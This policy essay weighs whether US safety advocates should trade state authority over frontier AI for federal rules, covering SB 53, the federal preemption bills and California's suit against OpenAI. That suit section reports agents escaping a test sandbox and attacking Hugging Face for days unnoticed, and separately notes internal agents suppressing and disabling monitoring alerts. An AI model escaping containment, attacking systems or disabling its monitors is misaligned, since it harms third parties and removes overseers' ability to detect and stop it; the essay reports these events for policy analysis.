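President Trump's December 2025 order gave the federal government its own role in these cases. According to Jung's article for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), the Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state AI laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.

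The task force's first target was Colorado's AI Act. In xAI's suit, a court blocked all enforcement three days after the state agreed to pause it. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, and in practical terms it was, since Colorado soon replaced the act. But the state had already stopped defending its power to enforce the law in the meantime, so the order is very weak evidence of how a judge would rule if a state contested the case. The act also concerned algorithmic discrimination, and arguments against it don't readily apply to a law about catastrophic risk.

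The department's next known intervention, in August, concerned a law further from frontier safety. It filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest gives a court the federal government's opinion without making the government a party to the case.

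The task force does not appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier law. The federal government has focused elsewhere. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that an administration proposal singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which the state had already repealed. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

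Jung, who wants federal oversight, considers litigation a poor substitute for a statute. A lawsuit can attack only one law at a time, the challenger must prove it unconstitutional, and the cases are long and complex. In Colorado the department could rely on a company that had already sued, and Jung expects cases it brings alone to be harder. The other agencies that Trump's order enlisted were also slow. As of late June, the Commerce Department was more than three months past its March deadline to identify "onerous" state laws.

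Frontier developers have had little reason to bring a suit that the department could support. The enacted laws cost them little, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and suing to keep safety practices secret would badly damage a company's reputation. A release ban or a shutdown order would give developers more reason to sue, so the lack of legal challenges to the current laws is weak evidence that a stronger mandate would go unchallenged.

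### The first year of SB 53

California's frontier law took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies' frameworks are public, but outsiders can see very little else of how the law is working. xAI's framework is the best-known case of minimal compliance, and Bullock contrasts it with the fuller frameworks its competitors typically publish.

Even less is known about incident reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records act, along with the confidential summaries of risk from internal use of models. The first official account of the incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, nobody outside the government can say how many reports developers have filed, if any. The office's yearly summaries will be anonymized, and the attorney general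 will start publishing similar reports on whistleblower disclosures, according to the National Law Review.

The number may well be small, because the law defines an incident narrowly. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which is a better candidate for an incident than the break-ins. SB 53's clause on deceptive models might cover this problem, but the company judges whether the problem materially increased catastrophic risk before any official does.

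No public record of a penalty under SB 53 has surfaced. After eleven months, that is little evidence of weak enforcement, especially for a law whose main effect is to produce documents, and it doesn't show that every company has complied. Basic questions were still open in November, when Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law. They treated as undecided which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also thought California needed to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

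### California v. OpenAI

The most forceful state action against a frontier developer in 2026 relied on laws much older than SB 53. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute.

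Bonta alleges that agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, and Bonta also alleges that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

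Each of the two laws turns these facts into a legal claim without saying anything about AI:

- The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. That makes the safety claims deceptive in the way a false claim about a car's brakes would be.
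- Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and he wants a court to order OpenAI to stop.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The claim of being singled out is a weak legal defense, since other companies' failures don't excuse one's own, but it suggests that the same legal theory would apply to OpenAI's competitors.

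The potential remedies go well beyond SB 53's fines. Bonta wants binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. But courts can count far more violations than that. In a 2022 case over the deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual marketing communications.

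If Bonta wins the orders he wants, a judge could in effect impose a safety standard on OpenAI's testing. A general law would then reach the fourth rung of the ladder, but only for one company and only after the damage was done. Other developers would take notice, but a settlement might set no standard for them, and a trial could be years away.

The suit also exposes a reporting gap that a better frontier statute could fill. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 loss-of-control incidents and admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A law that required companies to report loss of control even when no one was injured would have given the state the incidents as they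 happened.

Bonta's office still moved quickly. It announced its investigation in September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates the subpoena to September 30, less than seven weeks before the suit. The same announcement says the office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

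Attorneys general elsewhere have also used general laws this way. On October 14, eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI under their unfair and deceptive practices laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Those suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children. Florida had sued in June, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and possible penalties of $10,000 per violation. Florida's legislature had declined to pass the AI laws its governor wanted, so attorneys general can sue under general laws even in states that are unlikely to enact a frontier mandate.

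Enforcement under state unfair competition law may also survive preemption. The Great American AI Act would leave "generally applicable" state laws in force, and unfair competition law is a standard example. OpenAI could still argue that an order about how it tests unreleased models regulates AI development, which the draft would reserve to Congress. Even Frazier, who wants states kept out of frontier development, thinks they should police deceptive practices.

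### Can states run an audit system?

Bullock's doubts about state capacity are worth taking seriously because he doesn't want Congress to displace state laws wholesale. He thinks that the Illinois audit clause is well designed but that the state lacks the means to administer a complex technical program for companies based elsewhere. Without agency rules, he expects little to stop auditors from competing to please their clients except an uncertain risk of lawsuits. In his view, the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more capacity, expertise and money, and its agencies have spent decades learning to write complex regulations.

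The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Under the act, the center could license auditors and revoke their licenses, set conflict-of-interest rules and define the minimum contents of an audit. No state agency now has all of these powers over frontier auditors, or a comparable budget for using them.

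New York is a partial counterexample, since DIGIT, its new AI office, can write rules and collects fees from developers. Bullock grants that the state could use its rulemaking power to strengthen disclosure requirements, but he doubts that a financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. His doubt is justified for now, since the office announced its first full-time employee only in September. But a fee-funded office can grow, and New York's banking regulators have long supervised companies with headquarters elsewhere. DIGIT also has no audits to run, so its performance won't show whether a state could run them.

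California's plans address Bullock's concerns more directly. The Lost Coast Outpost reported that the November recommendations include auditor licensing, which is most of what Bullock admires in the federal draft. Having the state assign auditors would do more to prevent the race to the bottom he fears. Though still only plans, they show that the lack of legal authority is a flaw in particular statutes, which a legislature can fix in a single session.

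Expertise is much harder for a legislature to provide, because very few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and the companies can pay them far more than a state can. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, an adviser on the *Trust but Verify* guide, has joined OpenAI. California has gained at least one expert, Michael Chen, who helped write the guide and now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

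Private auditors would reduce the number of experts a state needs, because its staff would supervise the auditors instead of testing every model. The state would still need some experts, because officials who can't judge an evaluation themselves will struggle to tell whether an auditor is rigorous.

California's air quality regulator is a useful precedent for a state enforcing technical rules on a global industry. It has set emission standards for carmakers based in Detroit, Germany and Japan for more than half a century, and in 2015 it helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests. But a new AI office would not have the decades that the regulator had to build its laboratories, or the special permission it has in federal law to set its own standards.

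Greater federal capacity is so far mostly potential. Congress hasn't passed the draft, and it would still have to appropriate the $100 million that the draft authorizes. Bullock concedes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes a government caught by surprise and improvising with powers not designed for AI.

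Some state officials evidently want federal help. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Their request does not mean they would give up state rules, but they would have had less reason to make it if they were confident that states could handle the problem alone.

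How much the shortage matters depends on the mandate. Enforcing a duty of care or a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases takes lawyers more than engineers, and states have lawyers. Eight from Bonta's office are listed with him on the OpenAI complaint, and the office can hire outside experts for a single case. Audits against a state standard require a permanent agency that can write rules and revise them as models change. California could plausibly build one by 2028 if the legislature funds it, while Illinois would probably have to adopt California's standards.

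An emergency shutdown power would be the hardest for officials to use, because they would have to recognize a loss of control within hours. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, even though it had its own monitoring and full access to its systems. A state agency relying on the company's reports would have found out even later. To be of any use in a case like that, a shutdown law would need to require much faster reporting or put inspectors inside the company.

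## What state authority is worth in a trade for federal rules

State authority helps people who want to reduce catastrophic risk. States have used it to enact three frontier AI laws and could enact stronger ones. It also gives Congress text and experience to borrow, and gives AI companies a reason to accept federal rules. Advocates could lose some of each benefit in a trade.

### The laws already on the books

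Safety advocates would lose little if Congress replaced the three enacted state laws with a good federal equivalent. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would improve on them in places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, so developers would have to report some thefts and escapes that the state laws miss. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers, and developers would normally have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Bullock adds that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would let it reject one as thin as xAI's.

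Of the enacted state provisions, advocates would most regret losing the Illinois audit duty. A federal law limited to disclosure would not replace it. The June draft would replace it with a stronger duty, because licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. Developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

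The draft would also make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That would remove the threat of lawsuits, which Bullock sees as the main check on lenient auditors in Illinois, so keeping auditors strict would depend heavily on whether officials were willing to revoke a bad auditor's license.

Whistleblower protection is harder to compare. Bullock calls the June draft's provision a serious defect because it covers only employees who report a violation of federal law, and a dangerous project may be legal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on July's FRONTIER Act, calls the same provision the best-thought-out part of the draft because it covered the whole industry and employees couldn't sign their rights away. The FRONTIER Act dropped the provision, but state whistleblower laws may survive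 because the Act's preemption clause doesn't list them.

The June draft and the July bill would both preserve general laws like those California used to sue OpenAI. That suit was the strongest enforcement action any state took against a frontier developer in 2026, and states would mostly keep the authority to bring similar ones.

### Why a developer might follow one state's rule everywhere

A stronger state law is worth much more if it protects people outside the state. A model that a company releases only in Texas could still enable an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack that harms people in California.

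Companies often have good reasons to follow a large state's rule nationwide. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, and sells it everywhere. If California required an independent test of that model, the company would pay for the test once, and any dangerous behavior the tester found would be in every copy. Fixing it only for Californians would mean maintaining two versions. The company would save little by selling the unfixed version elsewhere, and after an accident it would have to explain to a jury why it had given only Californians the safer version.

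A developer could not easily avoid California's rules by ending sales there, because it would lose a large market and, if it kept its headquarters in the state, could still be subject to a rule about how it tests models.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls the same process in European regulation the Brussels effect. One of her conditions for it is that a company can't cheaply divide its product by market. A company can't easily divide its tests or published frameworks this way, but it can easily divide its releases by blocking users by location. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation there.

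A state ban on unsafe releases might therefore keep a model from the state's residents without protecting them from people who use it elsewhere. A testing standard is lower on the ladder than a release ban, but it may be worth more when only one state adopts it.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect the rest of the country and other countries. This is plainly true of disclosure, since anyone can read a framework published to satisfy California. Nobody yet knows whether a state law can change the models themselves nationwide, because no enacted frontier law requires a model to be safe.

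### A formula for future mandates

The value of a mandate that states have not yet passed can be estimated by multiplying four factors:

**Value = chance of enactment × chance of surviving in court × share effectively enforced × benefit if enforced**

The chance of enactment covers only the period when Congress would otherwise preempt the states. The share enforced is lower if the rule starts late or the agencies enforcing it are weak. The benefit is what the rule would achieve if developers fully complied for the whole period.

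The numbers below illustrate how the factors interact and are not estimates of risk. They assume a three-year period, as in the June draft, starting in early 2027. On this scale, 100 is the benefit of a California law that requires every frontier model to pass an independent test against a state minimum standard.

| Rule | Enacted | Survives in court | Share enforced | Benefit if enforced | Value |
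|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State mandate, judged on the 2025 record | 10% | 70% | 40% | 100 | 2.8 |
| State mandate, judged in late 2026 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 100 | 19.6 |
| Federal disclosure law | 100% | 90% | 40% | 10 | 3.6 |
| Federal audit law | 100% | 90% | 40% | 50 | 18 |

At the end of 2025, governors had kept a legal safety standard out of both frontier laws, so 10 percent seemed reasonable. The 70 percent reflects Becerra's promise and the three sessions in which California's legislature could act. A California law signed in autumn 2027 would bind developers for about two of the three years. If the state then made about 60 percent of it effective, the share enforced would be two thirds of that, or 40 percent.

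Federal enactment is set at 100 percent because the question is whether to accept a deal that would become law. Federal benefits include only what a federal law would add to the three state statutes. Disclosure would add little because the main developers already publish frameworks. The audit law gets 50 instead of 100 partly because Bullock found that the June draft might not require developers to act meaningfully on an auditor's recommendations.

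The break-even chance of a state mandate is the value of the federal law divided by 28, which is what the state mandate would be worth if it were certain to be enacted (70 percent of 40 percent of 100). That chance is 13 percent for the federal disclosure law and 64 percent for the audit law.

On the 2025 record, even a federal disclosure law was worth slightly more than waiting for the states to act. With the odds of late 2026, trading state authority for that law would give up more than five times the value it gained. The audit law was clearly worth accepting in 2025 and is now close to an even trade.

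The result for audits depends heavily on federal enforcement. If a reluctant Commerce Department made only 20 percent of the law effective, the law's value would fall to 9 and the break-even point to 32 percent, and the trade would look poor. If a committed department made 60 percent effective, the value would rise to 27, and advocates should accept the trade unless a state mandate were almost certain. Advocates who are unsure may learn more from studying the Commerce Department than from polling state legislators again.

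Multiplying averages also undervalues state authority, because states are most likely to act when the danger is greatest. Suppose the next three years are equally likely to be calm or alarming. If they are calm, the chance of enactment is 50 percent and the benefit is 50, and if they are alarming, the figures are 90 percent and 150. The averages are still 70 percent and 100, but the value of the state mandate rises from 19.6 to 22.4. The federal audit law is in force either way, so its value stays at 18 if its benefit varies in the same proportion. But in alarming years Congress might also strengthen its own rules or lift preemption, which would narrow the gap.

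The formula treats a state mandate as beneficial, which opponents would dispute. A badly written testing standard could direct safety staff to the wrong problems, which could make its benefit negative. The formula also leaves out everything after the third year, including the experience a federal agency would have gained by then.

### State laws as models for Congress

CSIS suggests that the state experiments could serve as a blueprint for a federal framework, and to some extent they already have. The June draft borrows from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual compliance audit of large developers, much like the one Illinois legislators had approved two months earlier.

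Preemption would not undo this borrowing, but Congress would lose the next set of state experiments. California's criteria for verification organizations are due in May 2027, and the first Illinois audits in 2028 should show what such an audit costs and whether it finds any problems. If Congress preempts both, it will have no other audit system to compare with its own. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by ordering the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the auditing market and on auditors' independence from the industry.

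A state program is also useful as a model only if Congress eventually legislates. California could run an excellent testing program for ten years without Congress copying it. This part of state authority's value is modest, and some of it is already secure.

### The threat of more state laws

AI companies have more reason to want a national rule when they expect several states to write strict ones. The changing terms of federal proposals suggest that the threat of strict state laws has worked. The 2025 moratorium would have displaced state AI laws in return for essentially nothing. Obernolte, who supported it, spent months looking for a Democratic partner and in June 2026 accepted audits and incident reports to get one. Seven weeks later he and Trahan introduced a bill with narrower preemption, and by September senators were discussing a duty of care.

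State legislation only partly explains these offers. Mythos and the summer's break-ins made federal rules more attractive to some Republicans, and the sponsors also needed Democratic votes. But most of the offers still included preemption, so someone in the negotiations evidently thought preempting state authority was worth making concessions.

This value is easy to count twice because it depends on the same probabilities as the formula. A threatened law gives advocates leverage only to the extent that states are likely to pass it and courts are likely to uphold it. But the strength of that leverage also depends on what the law would cost companies, while the formula measures the law's effect on the public. A badly designed state rule that did nothing for safety might still push developers to accept a good federal deal.

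Leverage also has no value to an advocate who rejects every trade on principle. Such an advocate can count the benefits of future state laws, but not the concessions a federal bargain would have brought. An advocate who does trade gives up the threat of new state laws, at least until preemption expires, and should get concessions that reflect that loss.

### The terms on offer

Four proposals that emerged between June and November 2026 show how much the terms vary.

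| Proposal | Strongest federal duty or power | Effect on state law | Expiry of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed auditors judge whether precautions are adequate | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | The same for the largest developers, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Bars new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | None |
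| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care and a power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws, with no text published | Not known |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Outside checks and emergency authority to stop dangerous models | Lets states adopt stronger protections | No ceiling to expire |

The June draft would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. State attorneys general could seek injunctions and receive the auditors' reports. Only the preemption clause would expire after three years. The federal duties would continue, so from 2030 developers could face both federal audits and new state mandates. For safety advocates, this difference in duration is one of the draft's best features, and it makes the draft better than a simple swap of state rules for federal ones.

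The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the federal government stronger powers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each violation could cost a developer $10 million a day. Auditors who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

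But the bill would require assessments of adequacy only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales would face only a compliance audit, however dangerous its model. The preemption would also have no expiry date. The bill itself will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

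*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft bill under discussion by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. These duties resemble the parts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act that governors stopped.

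If the final text matched that description, it would deserve a much higher score than the audit law in the worked example, perhaps as high as the state mandate. But the negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should hold and who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. A duty to have a "goal" of preventing catastrophe could also be much weaker than a duty to take reasonable care.

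Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support is notable because the White House had intervened against Utah's frontier bill. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, according to Targeted News Service, and she now wants that bill to set a minimum standard too.

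Neither plan had published bill text at that point. On these terms, advocates would gain federal rules and keep state authority, giving up almost nothing in return, but such a bill would be hard to enact.

### What "specifically regulating" would cover

The June draft's preemption clause looks narrow. Roll Call reported that Representative Trahan's office said it would displace the three frontier laws, California's law on summaries of training data, and part of another law on labeling AI content. Bullock thinks courts are unlikely to limit it to those laws.

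No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to compare it with similar phrases. Bullock reads it as narrower than "relating to", which can cover any law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice.

In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal law reserving the regulation of slaughterhouse operations to Congress preempted California's ban on selling certain meat. The Court reasoned that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and that if it were allowed, any state could regulate them by rewording its rules as sales bans. A state ban on releasing untested models would be in much the same position. The draft counts a developer's decision about whether a model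 is safe enough to deploy as part of "development", so its exemption for post-deployment activities would probably not protect the ban from preemption.

The clause would therefore cover most of the upper half of the ladder and extend well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace Texas's AI law, which bans developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace some state laws on chatbots and children. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment, and that a chatbot law becomes harder to classify as either one if companies can comply only by retraining a model.

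Such broad preemption is bad politics as well as bad policy. It gives child safety groups a reason to fight a bill that offers them nothing, and frontier safety advocates would gain nothing from preempting child safety laws.

The July bill solved much of this problem. Its preemption covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, and incident reporting, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill preserves laws protecting minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the original clause, now backs the bill, according to a later release from her office. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

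However, the July bill's narrower clause would bar what states are most likely to do next, including the most plausible California mandate for 2027, independent verification against a state standard. The bill's summary doesn't list duties of care, release bans or shutdown powers among the forbidden subjects, so states might still be able to pass them. But developers would argue that such rules conflict with the federal system, and the clause that preserves state rules on deployment mentions deployers and users but not developers. Safety advocates would therefore give up the most likely state mandate, while states would keep only an uncertain right to pass less likely ones. In return, advocates would get a federal version of that mandate, which is a reasonable exchange if the federal version works.

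### Expiry dates and gaps

A three-year limit on preemption reduces what states give up only if Congress lets the preemption expire. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year moratorium on new state and local taxes on internet access, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. By 2030, AI companies will have built their compliance programs around a single federal system and will lobby hard for an extension. Still, advocates are better off with a deadline, because Congress must act to extend the preemption and opponents can demand something in return.

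The July bill sets no end date for its ban on new state audit rules, so states would give up considerably more than under a temporary ban. If the ban lasted ten years, it would cover ten legislative sessions in California, under several governors and with much more capable models. For the trade to remain fair, Congress would have to keep improving the federal law over that period, and it rarely revises its laws that often.

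Preemption could also take effect before anything replaces the state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. ARI is right about the sequence, though the rules themselves may come sooner, since the bill gives officials 180 days to write them. But agencies often miss such deadlines, and companies can't hire licensed auditors until the first licenses are issued.

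*Congress moves at tech pace* raises the related danger that courts could strike down the federal duties after Congress had displaced the state ones. The compelled-speech objections to state disclosure laws also apply to federal laws, and a judge might strike down only the unconstitutional clause and leave the preemption in place.

Congress could fix both problems in the bill's text by delaying preemption until federal audits begin and ending it if a court blocks the federal duties or the agency misses its deadlines. A sponsor who expects the federal system to work would give up little by accepting these terms, and refusing them would leave states to bear the risk that it fails.

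### Whether to take the deal

Leicht thinks the June draft would be good for safety if it passed. He expects advocates' bargaining power to decline, and he stresses that the federal government needs to build regulatory capacity, which Bullock also believes. AI may soon require serious intervention that only federal agencies could carry out, and those agencies need years to learn how. On this argument, a weak law passed in 2027 could be worth far more than it achieves by 2030, because a competent regulator would exist when the country needed one. The worked example does not count that benefit.

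But it depends on officials who want to regulate, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick has been a skeptic. An agency that spent its first years approving cursory frameworks might make them the accepted standard. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about that July bill. Both federal texts give state attorneys general a role in enforcement, which would help against a company that published nothing or refused an audit. But a state attorney general can't write stricter federal standards, license better auditors or issue an emergency order.

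Events so far also count against Leicht's forecast of declining leverage. The offers improved between June and November, and California's next governor promised a mandate. He may still be right, since attention could shift to jobs and children, as he predicts. His case for making a deal early remains strong if the deal is for a federal audit law with adequate funding and a deadline on preemption, but not if it is for a disclosure law.

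Bullock thought the same draft would do more harm than good as written but was well worth fixing. As a fix, he would accept one-for-one preemption, in which Congress overrides a kind of state rule only if it enacts a federal rule on the same subject. The July bill comes close to that.

If the main harm of preemption is, as Bullock argues, the loss of stronger state laws in the next few years, this compromise doesn't remove it, because many of those laws would be about frontier safety. Limiting preemption to frontier safety only prevents needless damage to other laws. Bullock could reply that a strong federal audit system is worth more than the state audits it displaces, and the worked example suggests this is roughly true if federal enforcement is at least as good as the states'. But one-for-one preemption without an expiry date would still freeze the part of the law that most needs to change.

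Delay also has a downside, as Bullock insists. Without a statute, the executive branch will keep handling dangerous models case by case, with no hearing for companies and no standard for the public, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, proposed an earlier and more modest trade in 2025. According to Bullock, it would have created mandatory federal transparency rules slightly stronger than existing state laws and preempted some categories of state law in return. The offer was sensible at the time, because there was little evidence that states would enact anything beyond disclosure, and Bullock conceded that premature state rules could lock in bad policy. A slightly better national disclosure law could have been worth more than a 10 percent chance of a state mandate.

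Ball's trade would be a poor offer now. Developers already publish frameworks under California's law, so a federal law requiring the same would add little. The chance of a state mandate is also probably several times 13 percent, the break-even point for the disclosure law in the example. Someone who still favors the trade needs to argue that the proposed state mandates would be harmful or will fail.

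Other advocates reject preemption more broadly. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the preemption clause in the June draft a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling while the technology was still changing fast. He argues that the job of holding technology companies accountable has fallen to state lawmakers over two decades in which Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI left more room for a deal. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and thought the draft failed that test.

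Steinhauser's test is a good one if "preempts" includes the laws that states would have enacted. Almost any competent federal audit law would pass the test if compared only with today's statutes. The June draft probably fails when compared with what California may do in 2027, though the Senate's September terms might pass.

Refusing every trade is harder to defend, because supporters of preemption may also hold out, leaving the country with no federal law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI framework can help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The three frontier laws are so far too similar to support that complaint, but many Republican votes may still depend on preemption. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but wanted a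 bill that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Opponents of preemption can answer this objection by citing the November plans, which show that at least one Republican will support federal rules without it. But a bill without preemption would have to survive a Senate filibuster and get the signature of a president who has spent more than a year trying to stop state AI laws. Unless he changes his mind, refusing to trade probably means relying on the states until at least January 2029.
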